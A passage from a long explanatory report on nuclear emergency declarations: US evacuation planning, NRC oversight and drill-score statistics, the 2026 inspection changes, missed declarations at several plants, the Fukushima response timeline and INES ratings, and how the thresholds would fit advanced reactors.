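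The NRC's 2026 proposal is partly in line with McKenna's view. It would reserve automatic evacuation for the area at greatest risk, and elsewhere officials would act as conditions require. The NRC warns against relying on "a predetermined, prompt response that could do more harm than benefit". The change would probably reduce needless evacuations, but officials would have more to decide during an accident.

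### Whether people would follow the plan

Staged evacuation works only if most people outside the evacuated area stay put. Around Three Mile Island, many people left without instructions, which planners call a shadow evacuation. In the example above, the plan calls for 3,300 people to leave immediately. If a fifth of the others within 10 miles left too, more than 15,000 extra people would be on the roads, nearly five times the planned number.

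The NRC's approach is to give everyone an instruction, because people who hear nothing are more likely to leave. The standard recommendation therefore tells people in the rest of the zone to monitor the news and prepare. Most residents in a 2008 telephone survey said they were familiar with the emergency information they had received, but this does not show they would stay home while their neighbors drove away. Changing the advice often as the wind shifts could also make officials less credible.

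The traffic estimates used for recommendations leave out special events, such as a festival that fills the area with visitors. Plants currently have to update their estimates between censuses if the population changes enough, but the 2026 proposal would end that requirement. The NRC says that few plants have needed such updates and that the estimates already include a test of the effect of population growth.

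An average can also hide the people who have the most trouble leaving. The 2008 survey suggested that 6% of residents in the zones may live outside institutions and have disabilities or other needs, and that fewer than a third of this group had registered for help. At the example site, the group would include about 4,800 people, and more than 3,200 of them would not be on the county's list.

Other critics think the zones are too small. The *Petition for Rulemaking to Improve Emergency Planning Regulations* (2012) asked for a 25-mile evacuation planning zone. NIRS's *Briefing Paper on Emergency Preparedness at U.S. Nuclear Reactors* points out that the NRC's chairman advised Americans within 50 miles of Fukushima to leave, and that about 120 million people live that close to an American plant. In 2014 the NRC refused to expand the zones, saying their basis was still valid and existing plans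 gave reasonable assurance of protection.

State officials can already extend protective actions beyond 10 miles, and the task force expected them to do so if necessary. But an extension could include a large city or a county with no detailed plan, so Lochbaum wants to test such an extension. He does not expect the tests to reveal insurmountable problems, because neighboring authorities already work together in other disasters.

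## How the NRC checks declarations, and the record of late and wrong ones

When counties call out evacuation workers and governors order evacuations, they rely largely on what the company that runs the plant tells them. The NRC can question a declaration during an event, but it does most of its checking beforehand, in drills and inspections, or afterward, when inspectors compare the plant's records with its EALs.

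### Why the plant classifies its own emergency

The main reason is speed. The shift crew already has the readings and knows which gauges are unreliable and which pumps are out for maintenance. An official in another city would have to learn all this by phone from the crew members while they were trying to cool the reactor.

The company has a conflict of interest, since a missed declaration may have no consequences for it if nobody notices. Written thresholds and time-stamped records reduce the temptation not to declare. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026) also allows inspectors to treat a failure to report a missed declaration within an hour of discovering it as a separate violation.

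### What the NRC can see and do during an event

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. They can walk into the control room and look at the gauges themselves, but they don't work around the clock. When they are off duty, the agency depends on the plant to call the NRC's operations center in Rockville, Maryland, which has staff on duty day and night.

Plants need not start the data link that sends their readings to the NRC until they have declared an Alert or higher. The link therefore helps the NRC notice that an Alert should be a Site Area Emergency, but it is little help if the crew has missed the Alert.

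If NRC staff think a plant has declared the wrong emergency class, they can press its emergency director to reconsider, but the plant still makes the declaration. The NRC chairman has stronger powers under a reorganization plan that President Carter sent to Congress after Three Mile Island. In an emergency at a particular plant, the chairman can issue orders and advise civil authorities and the public without waiting for the other commissioners. A governor can also evacuate people regardless of the class the plant has declared.

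These powers could matter in an accident that lasts for hours, but they are too slow to correct a mistake in the first 15 minutes. They also carry a risk, because NRC officials may know less than plant staff, as they did about the release when they advised evacuation on March 30, 1979.

### How often plants declare an emergency

In 2013, American plants declared 29 Unusual Events and three Alerts, according to Lochbaum. With about 100 reactors operating, that is roughly one Unusual Event per reactor every three and a half years and one Alert every 33 years. The 1980 appendix estimated one or two Unusual Events a year at each reactor, several times the 2013 rate. Its estimate for Alerts, one every 10 to 100 years, was about right, although three Alerts in a single year are weak evidence.

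Site Area Emergencies are much rarer. There have been at least five since the present classes came into use:

| Date | Plant | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 25, 1982 | Ginna, New York | A steam generator tube ruptured |
| March 20, 1990 | Vogtle 1, Georgia | A truck hit a power line support in the switchyard, and the shut-down reactor lost AC power to its safety equipment |
| August 13, 1991 | Nine Mile Point 2, New York | An electrical fault disabled the control room alarms |
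| February 7, 1993 | Three Mile Island 1, Pennsylvania | An intruder drove into the turbine building |
| February 20, 2006 | LaSalle 1, Illinois | Staff could not at first verify that three control rods had gone fully into the core |

In January 2015, Lochbaum described the Site Area Emergency at LaSalle as the most recent. By then American reactors had run for roughly 3,300 reactor-years since the Ginna accident, with about one Site Area Emergency every 700 reactor-years. The 1980 estimate was one every 100 to 5,000 years.

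Counts of declarations from different decades are hard to compare because the thresholds have changed. The 1990 loss of power at Vogtle, which happened while the reactor was shut down for refueling, would now be an Alert. Under Revision 7, the trouble at LaSalle would probably be an Unusual Event unless it threatened core cooling. A fall in declarations could therefore mean safer plants, higher thresholds or more missed events.

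The low numbers also mean that shift managers get nearly all their experience of declaring emergencies from drills. If a reactor has six crews, each crew would declare an Unusual Event about once in 20 years at the 2013 rate, and an Alert about once in 200 years.

### The drill and exercise score

Each plant reports the share of its classifications, notifications and protective action recommendations that were both timely and accurate over the previous two years. This indicator counts real declarations as well as drills. A plant is Green at 90% or above, White below 90% and Yellow below 70%. White brings extra NRC oversight, and Yellow brings more. The indicator has no Red band because the NRC thought inspectors should judge such poor performance.

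The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains where the thresholds came from. Staff reviewed inspection reports on exercises from 1994 to 1997 and assumed that each exercise contained ten opportunities. They counted an opportunity as a success unless an inspector had reported a significant problem. This gave 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96%.

They then used the square root of the success rate, about 9.7, as the standard deviation in percentage points. Subtracting one standard deviation from 96% gave roughly 87%, which they rounded up to 90%. Subtracting three gave 67%, which they rounded up to 70%. The NRC concedes that this may not be a rigorous use of the standard deviation.

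It isn't, and the correct formula gives a very different answer. For a success rate p over n independent opportunities, the standard deviation is

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The NRC expected a plant with one reactor to have about 60 opportunities a year, or 120 over the two years. With p at 0.964, the standard deviation σ is 1.7 percentage points. A score of 90% is nearly four standard deviations below average, so a typical plant would fall below it by chance less than once in a thousand times. Real plants differ in skill and failures cluster within drills, so the true spread is wider. Still, the 90% threshold is much easier to meet than its derivation implies.

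The average can also hide failures concentrated in one task or one drill. Of the 120 opportunities, about 50 would be classifications, 50 notifications and 20 recommendations or notices of them. A plant that got everything else right could misclassify 12 of the 50 events, almost one in four, and still score 90%. The plant would also be Green if one team failed all eight opportunities in a full-scale drill and other teams failed only four of the remaining 112.

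A plant whose score is falling can schedule more drills to raise it. Some NRC staff worried that this would make the score less meaningful, but the agency came to see it as an advantage because the drills give plant staff more practice. That argument is fair if the purpose is training, but the added drills make the score harder to interpret as a measurement.

The NRC also saw that one team could go through many coached "dress rehearsals" before a scored drill, so it added a second indicator for participation. This indicator turns White if fewer than 80% of key emergency staff have taken part in drills, and Yellow below 60%. A drill counts toward participation only if it also counts toward the success score, so a plant can't put its best team in the scored drills and everyone else in unscored ones.

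### Why plants grade their own drills

The company's own evaluators decide which drill opportunities its staff failed, and NRC inspectors check a sample of the evaluators' work. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026) explains why a mistake in a drill is not normally a violation. Drills are supposed to expose mistakes, and penalizing a plant for admitting them would encourage it to overlook them.

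The NRC instead penalizes a plant that misses or ignores a mistake. A plant may receive a White finding if its evaluators fail to notice a wrong classification in a full-scale exercise, or if it fails to correct one. Inspectors generally expect a plant to fix a weakness in classification, notification or recommendations within 90 days.

This is a sensible way to get honest reports from people who would rather not make them. It depends on inspectors watching enough drills to catch evaluators who grade too leniently.

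### Whether success in drills predicts success in real events

There is little direct evidence either way. When the NRC tested the indicator on data from 70 plants, the plants with poor scores were generally those already known for declining emergency preparedness. This shows that the score agreed with inspectors' opinions, which came largely from exercises, but not how the same plants handled real events.

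Real declarations barely affect the score. At the 2013 rate, a reactor's Unusual Events would add about 0.6 opportunities a year, compared with about 60 from drills. Real declarations are also too rare to use for comparing plants. If crews nationwide got one in twenty wrong, there would be one or two errors a year.

The indicator also no longer separates good plants from bad ones. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that every indicator worse than Green from 2015 to 2024 involved plant transients, such as unplanned shutdowns, so no plant's drill score fell below 90% in those ten years. A crew can do well in a drill by correctly applying a wrong threshold, and Vogtle's score stayed at 90% or higher in 2015 and 2016, when two of its monitor thresholds were wrong by a factor of 42.

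A deeper limitation of drills is that the participants know an emergency is coming, so they look for the EAL threshold that the scenario will cross. A crew on an ordinary night shift does not expect an emergency and may treat a falling water level as a maintenance problem. Drills therefore test whether people can classify an emergency when they are looking for one, but not whether they would think to look during a real event. In the failures at Oyster Creek and Davis-Besse described below, people did not think to look.

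Unannounced drills help a little, although operators still know they are in a simulator. A better test might be to have the simulated plant cross a minor threshold during a routine training session about something else, without telling the operators, and see whether anyone mentions it.

### How the NRC grades a failure

Inspectors assign each significant failure a color, from Green for very low safety significance through White and Yellow to Red for the highest. For most reactor equipment, the color depends on how much the failure raises the chance of core damage. An emergency plan matters only once an accident is happening, so for failures in emergency preparedness the NRC ignores the probability of the accident and considers how the failure would have affected the response.

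For an EAL that inspectors find to be defective before any accident, the usual grades are:

| Effect of the defect | General Emergency | Site Area Emergency | Alert or Unusual Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant would not declare the class | Yellow | White | Green |
| The plant would declare it late, using another threshold | White | Green | Green |

If another threshold would still lead to a General Emergency declaration on time, the finding is only Green. This gives plants credit for the overlap built into the scheme. The other threshold must already have been in the approved scheme before anyone found the defect.

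Declaring too high a class in a real event also results in at least a Green finding. The finding can be White if officials respond by telling people to shelter or by closing schools, and Yellow if they evacuate the public. The same misjudgment can therefore receive different colors depending on what a governor decides, which is hard on the plant but reflects the harm done. The NRC also tells inspectors that it encourages conservative decisions when events are uncertain, and they must weigh mitigating factors before choosing any color above Green.

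The NRC generally grades failures in real events as more serious than defects found in inspections, because people may have been at risk. The grade depends on the class the plant should have declared, so a crew can't reduce the penalty by declaring too low a class.

The penalty for a late or wrong declaration is usually more inspection and public embarrassment, seldom a fine. The NRC combines a plant's findings and indicators in a table called the Action Matrix, and the plant's column determines how closely the NRC watches it. Few plants leave the first column, which is the best category. For 2025, it held 90 of 95 operating reactors, according to RTO Insider's *NRC Finds Minor Violations, Elevates Oversight of 5 Reactors* (2026).

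### What the 2026 overhaul changed

On March 25, 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved the largest revision of this system since it began in 2000. The NRC (2026) says that this revision, changes from 2025 and a separate proposal on security together cut routine inspection hours by 38%. Resident inspectors will stay and take on some of the work of visiting specialists.

The main change for emergency declarations is that three inspections move from every year to every two years. They cover drills, changes to EALs and emergency plans, and the upkeep of the emergency program. Inspectors will check the drill scores on the same two-year cycle. If a company runs part of its emergency program centrally for several plants, the NRC will inspect that part once per cycle instead of separately at each plant.

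Other changes affect the consequences of a failure. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes two from earlier in the year:

- A White finding that the plant identifies itself no longer counts in the Action Matrix, though inspectors still follow it up.
- Several White findings no longer add up to move a plant from the second column to the third.

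Under new screening rules in effect since May 18, inspectors also formally report fewer minor problems, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Plants must still correct these problems.

NRC staff justified the cuts partly by improved safety. The yearly number of events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60% over 25 years, and the average number of findings above Green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before. These figures are much stronger evidence of how well plants avoid accidents than of whether a crew would recognize one. On emergency preparedness, the staff said past inspections had not revealed problems significant enough to need a yearly visit.

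That may be right. Annual inspections missed Vogtle's transposed thresholds for two years, so how often inspectors visit may matter less than what they check. Giving plants a reason to report their own errors is also a good idea for calculation mistakes, which outsiders struggle to find. Southern Nuclear found the first Vogtle error itself. But with a longer gap between inspections, a wrong number can go unnoticed for longer, and the drill score is unlikely to reveal it.

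The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) orders an assessment of the combined effect of these and other regulatory changes within two years of the final licensing rules, and allows the staff to readjust inspections if safety declines significantly. The assessment would be more useful if it counted missed and late declarations separately, since they would hardly show up in the general safety figures.

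E&E News' *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* reported a staff recommendation to eliminate the NRC office that coordinates nuclear security and emergency response.

### Declarations that went wrong

On August 6, 2005, sea grass clogged screens at the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, on the north side of the structure that draws cooling water from a canal. Over about 60 minutes, the water level behind the screens fell past the threshold for an Unusual Event and then the one for an Alert. The operators recognized neither, which the NRC (2006) attributed to their failure to use the plant's EAL table properly. The finding was White. It was the plant's second White finding for emergency preparedness within a year, and it moved the plant to the third column of the Action Matrix. Under the 2026 rules, two White findings would not be enough to move a plant there.

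**Oyster Creek, 2004–05.** The plant had received an earlier White finding for being too slow to fix an incorrect value in its barrier matrix. When engineers changed the control rod pattern near the end of a fuel cycle, the plant updated its emergency operating procedures but left the incorrect value in the matrix. No accident happened, but in one, operators would have had to notice that the two documents disagreed, which could have delayed the declaration of a Site Area Emergency or a General Emergency.

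An explosion occurred in the switchyard of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio at 12:49 a.m. on June 25, 2009. The plant reported an Alert at 11:44 a.m., 10 hours and 55 minutes later, according to the NRC's event log. The NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding* (2010) faulted the plant for failing to apply its classification scheme during a real event. An explosion is hard to overlook, so the staff probably either didn't connect it with an EAL or thought it didn't qualify.

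The declaration at LaSalle, Illinois, on February 20, 2006, is the best candidate for one that was too high, though calling it a mistake would be unfair. A reactor that will not shut down is dangerous, and the crew could not rule out that danger until they verified the position of the three rods.

**Vogtle, Georgia, 2008–13 and 2014–16.** Neither of the plant's two sets of wrong monitor thresholds coincided with an accident.

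### Which failures a better threshold would have prevented

| Case | Main cause | Would a better threshold have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Oyster Creek, August 2005 | The crew did not check the EALs properly | Probably not; the level was measurable and the limits were written down |
| Oyster Creek, 2004–05 | A wrong number, left uncorrected | Yes, if a change to the operating procedure had triggered a check of the EAL |
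| Davis-Besse, 2009 | The crew did not apply the EALs to an explosion | Perhaps, if the wording left doubt about which explosions counted |
| LaSalle, 2006 | Missing or unclear rod position readings | No; the crew needed a better indication |
| Vogtle, both periods | Errors in calculating or copying numbers | Yes; independent checks of the values should have caught them |

The industry later changed the threshold that applied at Davis-Besse. Under Revision 6, an explosion is an Alert only if it affects safety equipment, so one that damaged only the switchyard would probably not qualify today. This removes a doubtful Alert, but the crew now has to find out what the explosion damaged.

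None of these cases clearly repeated what happened at Three Mile Island, where staff saw the core temperature readings and refused to believe them. Competing tasks may have distracted the crew at Oyster Creek, who were dealing with a clogged intake as the water level fell. Inspectors may undercount disbelief and distraction because both are hard to prove afterward.

The August 2005 failure at Oyster Creek is the most worrying for the scheme as a whole, because the crew failed to declare two emergency classes in a row even though the threshold was observable and fixed in advance and the water level took an hour to fall. An alarm set at the EAL value and labeled with the emergency class would have addressed that failure more directly than rewording the threshold.

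## Fukushima Daiichi and the INES severity scale

No American plant has declared a General Emergency under the current emergency classes, so the best test of fixed thresholds in a severe accident comes from Japan. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the cores of three reactors melted. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), reported within minutes that the plant had crossed the first threshold. The government then took more than three hours to declare an emergency, and nobody ordered an evacuation for more than five hours.

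### The two triggers in Japan's 1999 law

In September 1999, workers at a uranium processing plant in Tokai accidentally started a chain reaction, and two of them died. The government responded with a new law on nuclear disasters, according to The Japan Times' *Basic nuclear policy questioned* (2011). Japanese Law Translation's English text of the law, the *Act on Special Measures Concerning Nuclear Emergency Preparedness* (1999), contains two triggers.

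Under Article 10, the plant's emergency manager must immediately notify the minister, the governor and the local mayors if radiation near the site boundary exceeds a limit. Regulations under the law added plant conditions that also required notification, including the loss of all AC power at an operating reactor for at least five minutes. In its own plan, TEPCO aimed to send the notice by fax within 15 minutes.

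Article 15 covers a "nuclear emergency situation". Its triggers are a higher radiation level or an event that indicates such an emergency, for example when a boiling water reactor loses its normal water supply and its emergency systems cannot inject water. The minister must "immediately" report the situation to the prime minister, who must then immediately declare the emergency and instruct local leaders to evacuate or shelter people.

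US plants declare their own emergencies, whereas a Japanese plant could only report that it had met a threshold, and declaring an emergency required two politicians. Japanese law also defined an emergency as an abnormal release outside the site, but allowed a declaration for an event that only indicated one. Officials who received a report about failed pumps could therefore debate whether it described an emergency.

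### March 11 and 12, 2011

The government's Investigation Committee reconstructed the response in *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter of its interim report, and revised the account in its final report. The evacuation times below come from the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, and the time of the power loss comes from an American Nuclear Society chronology.

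| Time | Event | Since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| March 11, 15:37 | The tsunami has cut off all AC power | |
| 15:42 | TEPCO sends the Article 10 notice | 5 minutes |
| 16:45 | TEPCO reports an Article 15 event at Units 1 and 2 | 63 minutes |
| 17:35 | The industry minister agrees to a declaration | 50 minutes |
| 17:42 | The minister goes to the prime minister | 7 minutes |
| By 18:30 | The prime minister agrees | Up to 48 minutes |
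| 19:03 | The government declares a nuclear emergency | About 33 minutes |
| 20:50 | Fukushima Prefecture orders evacuation within 2 km | 107 minutes |
| 21:23 | The government orders evacuation within 3 km and sheltering out to 10 km | 33 minutes |
| March 12, 05:44 | The government extends the evacuation to 10 km | 8 hours 21 minutes |
| 18:25 | The government extends it to 20 km | 12 hours 41 minutes |

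The last extension came almost three hours after a hydrogen explosion wrecked the Unit 1 reactor building. On March 15 the government also told people between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors.

### What the triggers got right

Staff could issue the first notice without understanding what was happening inside the reactors, because they could see that the power was out and the regulation required them to report it. The notice wrongly included Units 4 and 5, which had already been shut down for inspection, but the mistake did no harm and TEPCO corrected it six weeks later.

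A trigger based only on radiation would have been much slower. Radiation at the main gate began to climb shortly after 04:00 on March 12, more than twelve hours after the first notice. The IAEA records that a monitor reading near the site boundary exceeded the legal criterion of 0.5 millisieverts (50 mrem) per hour at 15:29 that day, nearly 24 hours after the notice.

TEPCO also sent the Article 15 report without proof of damage. The flood had disabled the batteries at Units 1 and 2 as well, so operators could not read the water level or tell whether any cooling system was running. TEPCO assumed the worst and reported that the emergency systems could not inject water. The American guide's "cannot be determined" rule for boiling water reactors is based on the same reasoning. TEPCO did not reach its conclusion until 16:36, about an hour after the gauges lost power, and a rule with a deadline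 might have led it to do so sooner.

### A gauge that failed high

The assumption was right for Unit 1 but wrong for Unit 2. At 21:01 plant staff warned that Unit 2's fuel would be uncovered by about 21:40, and the prime minister then issued his first evacuation order. Unit 2's cooling system was still working, which staff confirmed almost six hours later. TEPCO later estimated that the water in Unit 1 had fallen to the top of the fuel at 18:10, that fuel damage began at 18:50, and that the water was below the bottom of the fuel by 19:40.

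Staff didn't see this because the water gauge was wrong. At about 21:19 they powered it with temporary batteries, and it showed the water 20 centimeters above the fuel. If TEPCO's estimate is correct, the gauge was off by more than three meters.

The Investigation Committee's *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* explains how this can happen. The gauge compares the pressure of the water in the reactor with the pressure of a reference column, a pipe of water that should always be full to the same height. For Unit 1, the committee's figures amount to this conversion:

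L = 103.3 × (ΔP + 78.53) − 3,000

L is the water level in millimeters relative to the top of the fuel. ΔP is the reactor-side pressure minus the reference pressure, in kilopascals, and is normally negative. If heat boils away some of the reference column, the reference pressure falls and ΔP moves closer to zero, so the reading rises even though the reactor has gained no water. An error of 10 kilopascals adds about a meter to the reading.

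Once the water in the reactor falls below the lower pipe's inlet, the gauge no longer measures it. The committee calculated that if the water in both pipes had boiled down as far as the containment wall, ΔP would settle at −67.42. The formula then gives a level about 1.85 meters below the top of the fuel, however little water remains. From about 12:35 on March 12, one of Unit 1's gauges was stuck at 1.7 meters below the top of the fuel, and from about 16:45 the second was stuck at the same level.

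The usual way to check whether a reading is valid is to compare it with another channel, but that failed here because both channels had the same fault and agreed with each other. Other evidence showed that the readings were wrong. A team that entered the Unit 1 building after 21:51 received up to 80 mrem in about ten seconds, and at 23:50 the first available reading of containment pressure was above the design limit. The faulty reading also stayed flat for a long time while fire engines pumped water in, which should have raised suspicion.

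### Two hours and eighteen minutes in Tokyo

TEPCO's Article 15 report reached the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then Japan's nuclear regulator, at 16:45. NISA did its own technical check before going to the minister. When the minister and NISA officials met Prime Minister Naoto Kan, he asked whether the reactors might explode or melt down, how much power each unit produced and what the law said. The officials could not answer many of his questions and had brought no legal texts. Kan then left for a meeting of party leaders at about 18:12 and gave his approval after it ended.

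Kan's questions were reasonable, but the declaration did not require answers to them. Nobody in the room knew more about the reactors than the people who had sent the report, so the discussion took time without better informing the decision. Kan was also dealing with a tsunami that had killed thousands, which is a good argument for not making a declaration depend on the prime minister's availability.

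The law called for evacuation instructions at the same time as the declaration, but the government issued its first evacuation order two hours and twenty minutes later.

Information reached Tokyo slowly throughout. TEPCO's head office had a live video link to the plant, but almost none of the staff at NISA's emergency center knew this, and they relied on telephone calls through TEPCO employees. Kan's group met apart from the officials in the basement crisis center, where mobile phones did not work. The group gathered mainly on an underground mezzanine until the evening of March 12, then moved to the fifth floor. World Nuclear News' *Fault lines in Japanese nuclear regime* quotes the inquiry's interim report as finding "insufficient communication" between the two groups.

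The effect of the delay is hard to judge. Unit 1's containment held through most of the night, so the people nearest the plant had several hours to leave before radiation rose at the gate. The delay may also have affected the plant, because TEPCO had agreed not to vent Unit 1 until the nearby town of Okuma was empty. Confirmation that the town was empty came at 09:02 on March 12, and by then high radiation around the valves was slowing the venting work.

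The current American guide requires a plant to declare a General Emergency after 15 minutes with neither AC power nor vital battery power. Fukushima's operators put the loss of the batteries at 15:50. On the American timetable, a declaration would have been due at about 16:05 and a recommendation to evacuate the area within two miles by 16:20, four and a half hours before the prefecture's order. This comparison makes the American scheme look somewhat better than it should, because the threshold dates from after Fukushima, and broken roads and telephone lines would have slowed any evacuation.

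### The toll of the evacuation

The extension to 10 km brought the number of residents under evacuation orders to 51,207, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment. Patients in hospitals and nursing homes were among those who had to leave as the zone grew. NAIIC (2012), the independent commission set up by Japan's parliament, attributed at least 60 patient deaths by the end of March to complications of the evacuation. Some had spent hours on buses without medical care and arrived at places that could not treat them.

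The longer-term count is much higher and harder to interpret. Japan's Reconstruction Agency lists more than 2,300 "disaster-related deaths" in Fukushima Prefecture, mostly of elderly people. The figure covers deaths from exhaustion, interrupted care and the strain of displacement. It is an upper estimate of the evacuation's toll because it also includes people whom the earthquake and tsunami drove from their homes.

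An earlier warning might have prevented some of the hospital deaths, because staff would have had more time to find ambulances and beds.

### What Japan and the United States changed

Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. A chapter of the amended emergency law, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Special Measures for Responding to Nuclear Disasters* (1999), gives the regulator's emergency guide a legal basis. Under that guide, Japan adopted EALs with three classes: Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. A Site Area Emergency corresponds to an Article 10 notice and a General Emergency to an Article 15 emergency, so the new scheme keeps the old triggers.

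More importantly, each class now has specific actions attached. In a General Emergency, people within about 5 km evacuate before any release, and those between 5 and 30 km shelter at first. Hospital patients and others who need more time start moving earlier, at the Site Area Emergency stage. The prime minister still formally declares the emergency, but there is less to discuss because the actions are already set.

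The American changes started with spent fuel pools. The pool at Unit 4 held more than 1,300 fuel assemblies, and after the power failed nobody could read its temperature or water level. On March 16 the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, told Congress he believed the pool had no water left. That afternoon, Japan time, a helicopter crew saw that water still covered the fuel. A working gauge would have settled the question. The NRC's 2012 order requiring pool gauges, and the EALs based on them, were meant to prevent the same uncertainty in another accident.

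Revision 6 of the industry guide also added the threshold for losing AC and battery power together. The NRC asked plants to show that they had enough staff and working communications for a long blackout affecting every reactor on a site, because plans had mostly assumed trouble at one reactor at a time.

### The INES scale

While officials were deciding whom to move, journalists wanted to know how bad the accident was. Governments answer that question with a different tool, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). According to the NRC, experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency began designing it in 1989, and countries have used it since 1990. Its main purpose is to help technical people, the media and the public understand one another about an event's significance, according to *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* by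 ARPANSA, Australia's radiation regulator.

These are the levels in the IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2008). The releases are in terabecquerels (TBq) of iodine-131 or its equivalent, and one terabecquerel is 27 curies.

| Level | Name | Release to the air that is enough for this level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | More than several tens of thousands of TBq |
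| 6 | Serious accident | Thousands to tens of thousands |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Hundreds to thousands |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to hundreds |
| 3 | Serious incident | Set by other criteria |
| 2 | Incident | Set by other criteria |
| 1 | Anomaly | Set by other criteria |
| 0 | Deviation | No safety significance |

INES rates events on three criteria. The first is radioactive releases and doses to people. The second is damage inside the plant, such as melted fuel or high radiation in working areas. The third is the failure of safety layers, or how close the event came to causing harm. An event receives the highest level that any of the three supports. Three Mile Island is rated Level 5 because of its ruined core. Its release of 15 curies of iodine, about half a terabecquerel, would not have reached Level 4 on its own.

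### Fukushima's climb to Level 7

NISA gave Unit 1 a provisional Level 4 rating on March 12. On March 18 it rated Units 1, 2 and 3 at Level 5 each. On April 12 it rated them together at Level 7, the same level as the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

The last step followed new estimates of the release. INES converts cesium-137 to iodine by multiplying by 40, because cesium stays in the environment much longer:

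Equivalent release = iodine-131 + 40 × cesium-137

NISA estimated that the plant released 130,000 TBq of iodine and 6,100 TBq of cesium, equivalent to about 370,000 TBq of iodine-131. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate advisory body, estimated 150,000 TBq and 12,000 TBq, equivalent to 630,000 TBq. The two totals differ by a factor of 1.7, but both are far above the threshold for Level 7.

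Most of that material had escaped in March. The new rating did not change the evacuation zone. The day before, the government had announced further evacuations beyond 20 km, based on expected doses to residents.

| | Emergency classes and EALs | INES |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What response does the plant's condition call for now? | How serious was the event? |
| Timing | Within 15 minutes of the first indications, in the US | A provisional rating in hours or days, and a final one when the facts are known |
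| Evidence | Readings and reports at hand, including signs of what may happen next | Estimated releases and doses, confirmed damage, failed safety layers |
| Who decides | The plant's emergency director | National authorities |
| Action attached | Notifying officials, staffing response centers, recommending protection for the public | Informing the public and the IAEA |

### Criticism of INES

The rise from 4 to 7 made it look as though the accident was getting worse in April or the government had been hiding something. Defenders of the scale reply that early ratings are openly provisional. *The International Nuclear Event Scale*, from Japan's atomic research agency (JAEA), notes that a country gives a final rating later and explains any difference. This is a fair reply to the charge of concealment, but it also means that INES is least informative in the first days of an accident, when the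 public most wants information. A rating with a stated range, such as "at least Level 5", would have remained correct after the rise to 7.

Another complaint is that the levels are not evenly spaced. World Nuclear News' *Event scale revised for further clarity* described each level as designed to be ten times more severe than the last, while Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* warns against reading the levels as fixed multiples. The release figures for Levels 4 to 7 rise roughly tenfold per level, but the severity of a failed safety system at Level 2 cannot be calculated in a comparable way.

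The scale also stops at 7. Chernobyl released about 5.2 million TBq of iodine equivalent, 8 to 14 times the Japanese estimates for Fukushima, and yet the two accidents share a level. In 2011 the geophysicist David Smythe proposed an open-ended magnitude instead, similar to those for earthquakes:

M = log₁₀(20 × R)

R is the release in terabecquerels of iodine equivalent. Chernobyl scores 8.0 and Fukushima 6.9 or 7.1, depending on which April estimate is used. This measure separates the largest accidents better, but it does not help with the far more common events in which nothing escapes. It also needs a release estimate, which took a month for Fukushima.

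The IAEA advises against using INES ratings to compare the safety of countries or companies, because serious events are too few for meaningful statistics and countries differ in how readily they report minor ones. A country with many Level 1 events may simply report a larger share of them than other countries do.

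## Adapting the scheme to small and advanced reactors

The thresholds that the NRC and the industry added after Fukushima apply to large water-cooled reactors, the only kind now in commercial use in the United States. Several companies want to build smaller reactors, or reactors cooled by helium, liquid metal or molten salt. Many existing EALs would not apply to these designs, and some would trigger an emergency declaration at a plant with nothing wrong. Revision 6 of NEI 99-01 excludes small modular reactors, which the NRC defines as producing up to 1,000 megawatts of heat per module. Each module is a single reactor, and a plant may have several.

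### Why the old thresholds do not fit

A reactor's stock of fission products and its decay heat are both roughly proportional to its power. An hour after shutdown, a 200-megawatt reactor gives off about 2 megawatts of heat, compared with 27 at Three Mile Island. Some designs can shed that much heat through the vessel wall without pumps or electricity, which is called passive cooling.

Accidents in such reactors should therefore unfold more slowly, so the durations in the EALs need to change. Under the existing scheme, 15 minutes without AC power is a Site Area Emergency. Westinghouse designed the AP1000, a large reactor with passive cooling, to go 72 hours without AC power. If a small helium-cooled reactor loses its coolant, the fuel may not reach its highest temperature for a day or more.

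Temperature thresholds also fail for some advanced reactors. The coolant leaves a typical sodium-cooled reactor at about 950°F, well above the 700°F that indicates a potential loss of cladding in a pressurized water reactor. Helium leaves some gas-cooled designs at almost 1,400°F, above even the 1,200°F that indicates a loss.

The three barriers are harder to replace. Many helium-cooled designs use coated-particle fuel, in which layers of carbon and silicon carbide form a barrier around each grain of uranium. A 200-megawatt core can hold about four billion of these particles. If one in 100,000 is defective when made, the core starts with 40,000 failures. Revision 7's usual standard for a cladding loss, 2% damage, would mean 2,000 times as many failures. Some of these designs also have a building designed to vent helium after a leak, because the particles are supposed to hold in the radioactive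 material.

Some molten salt reactors dissolve the fuel in the coolant, so they have no cladding. Such a plant would always be in an Alert under a literal reading of the barrier matrix, because the cladding would count as a lost barrier. A salt leak would release fuel and coolant together, while xenon and krypton bubble out of the salt during normal operation and collect in a separate gas system. A designer has to define the plant's barriers before anyone can write thresholds for losing them.

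### An easier case: large passive reactors

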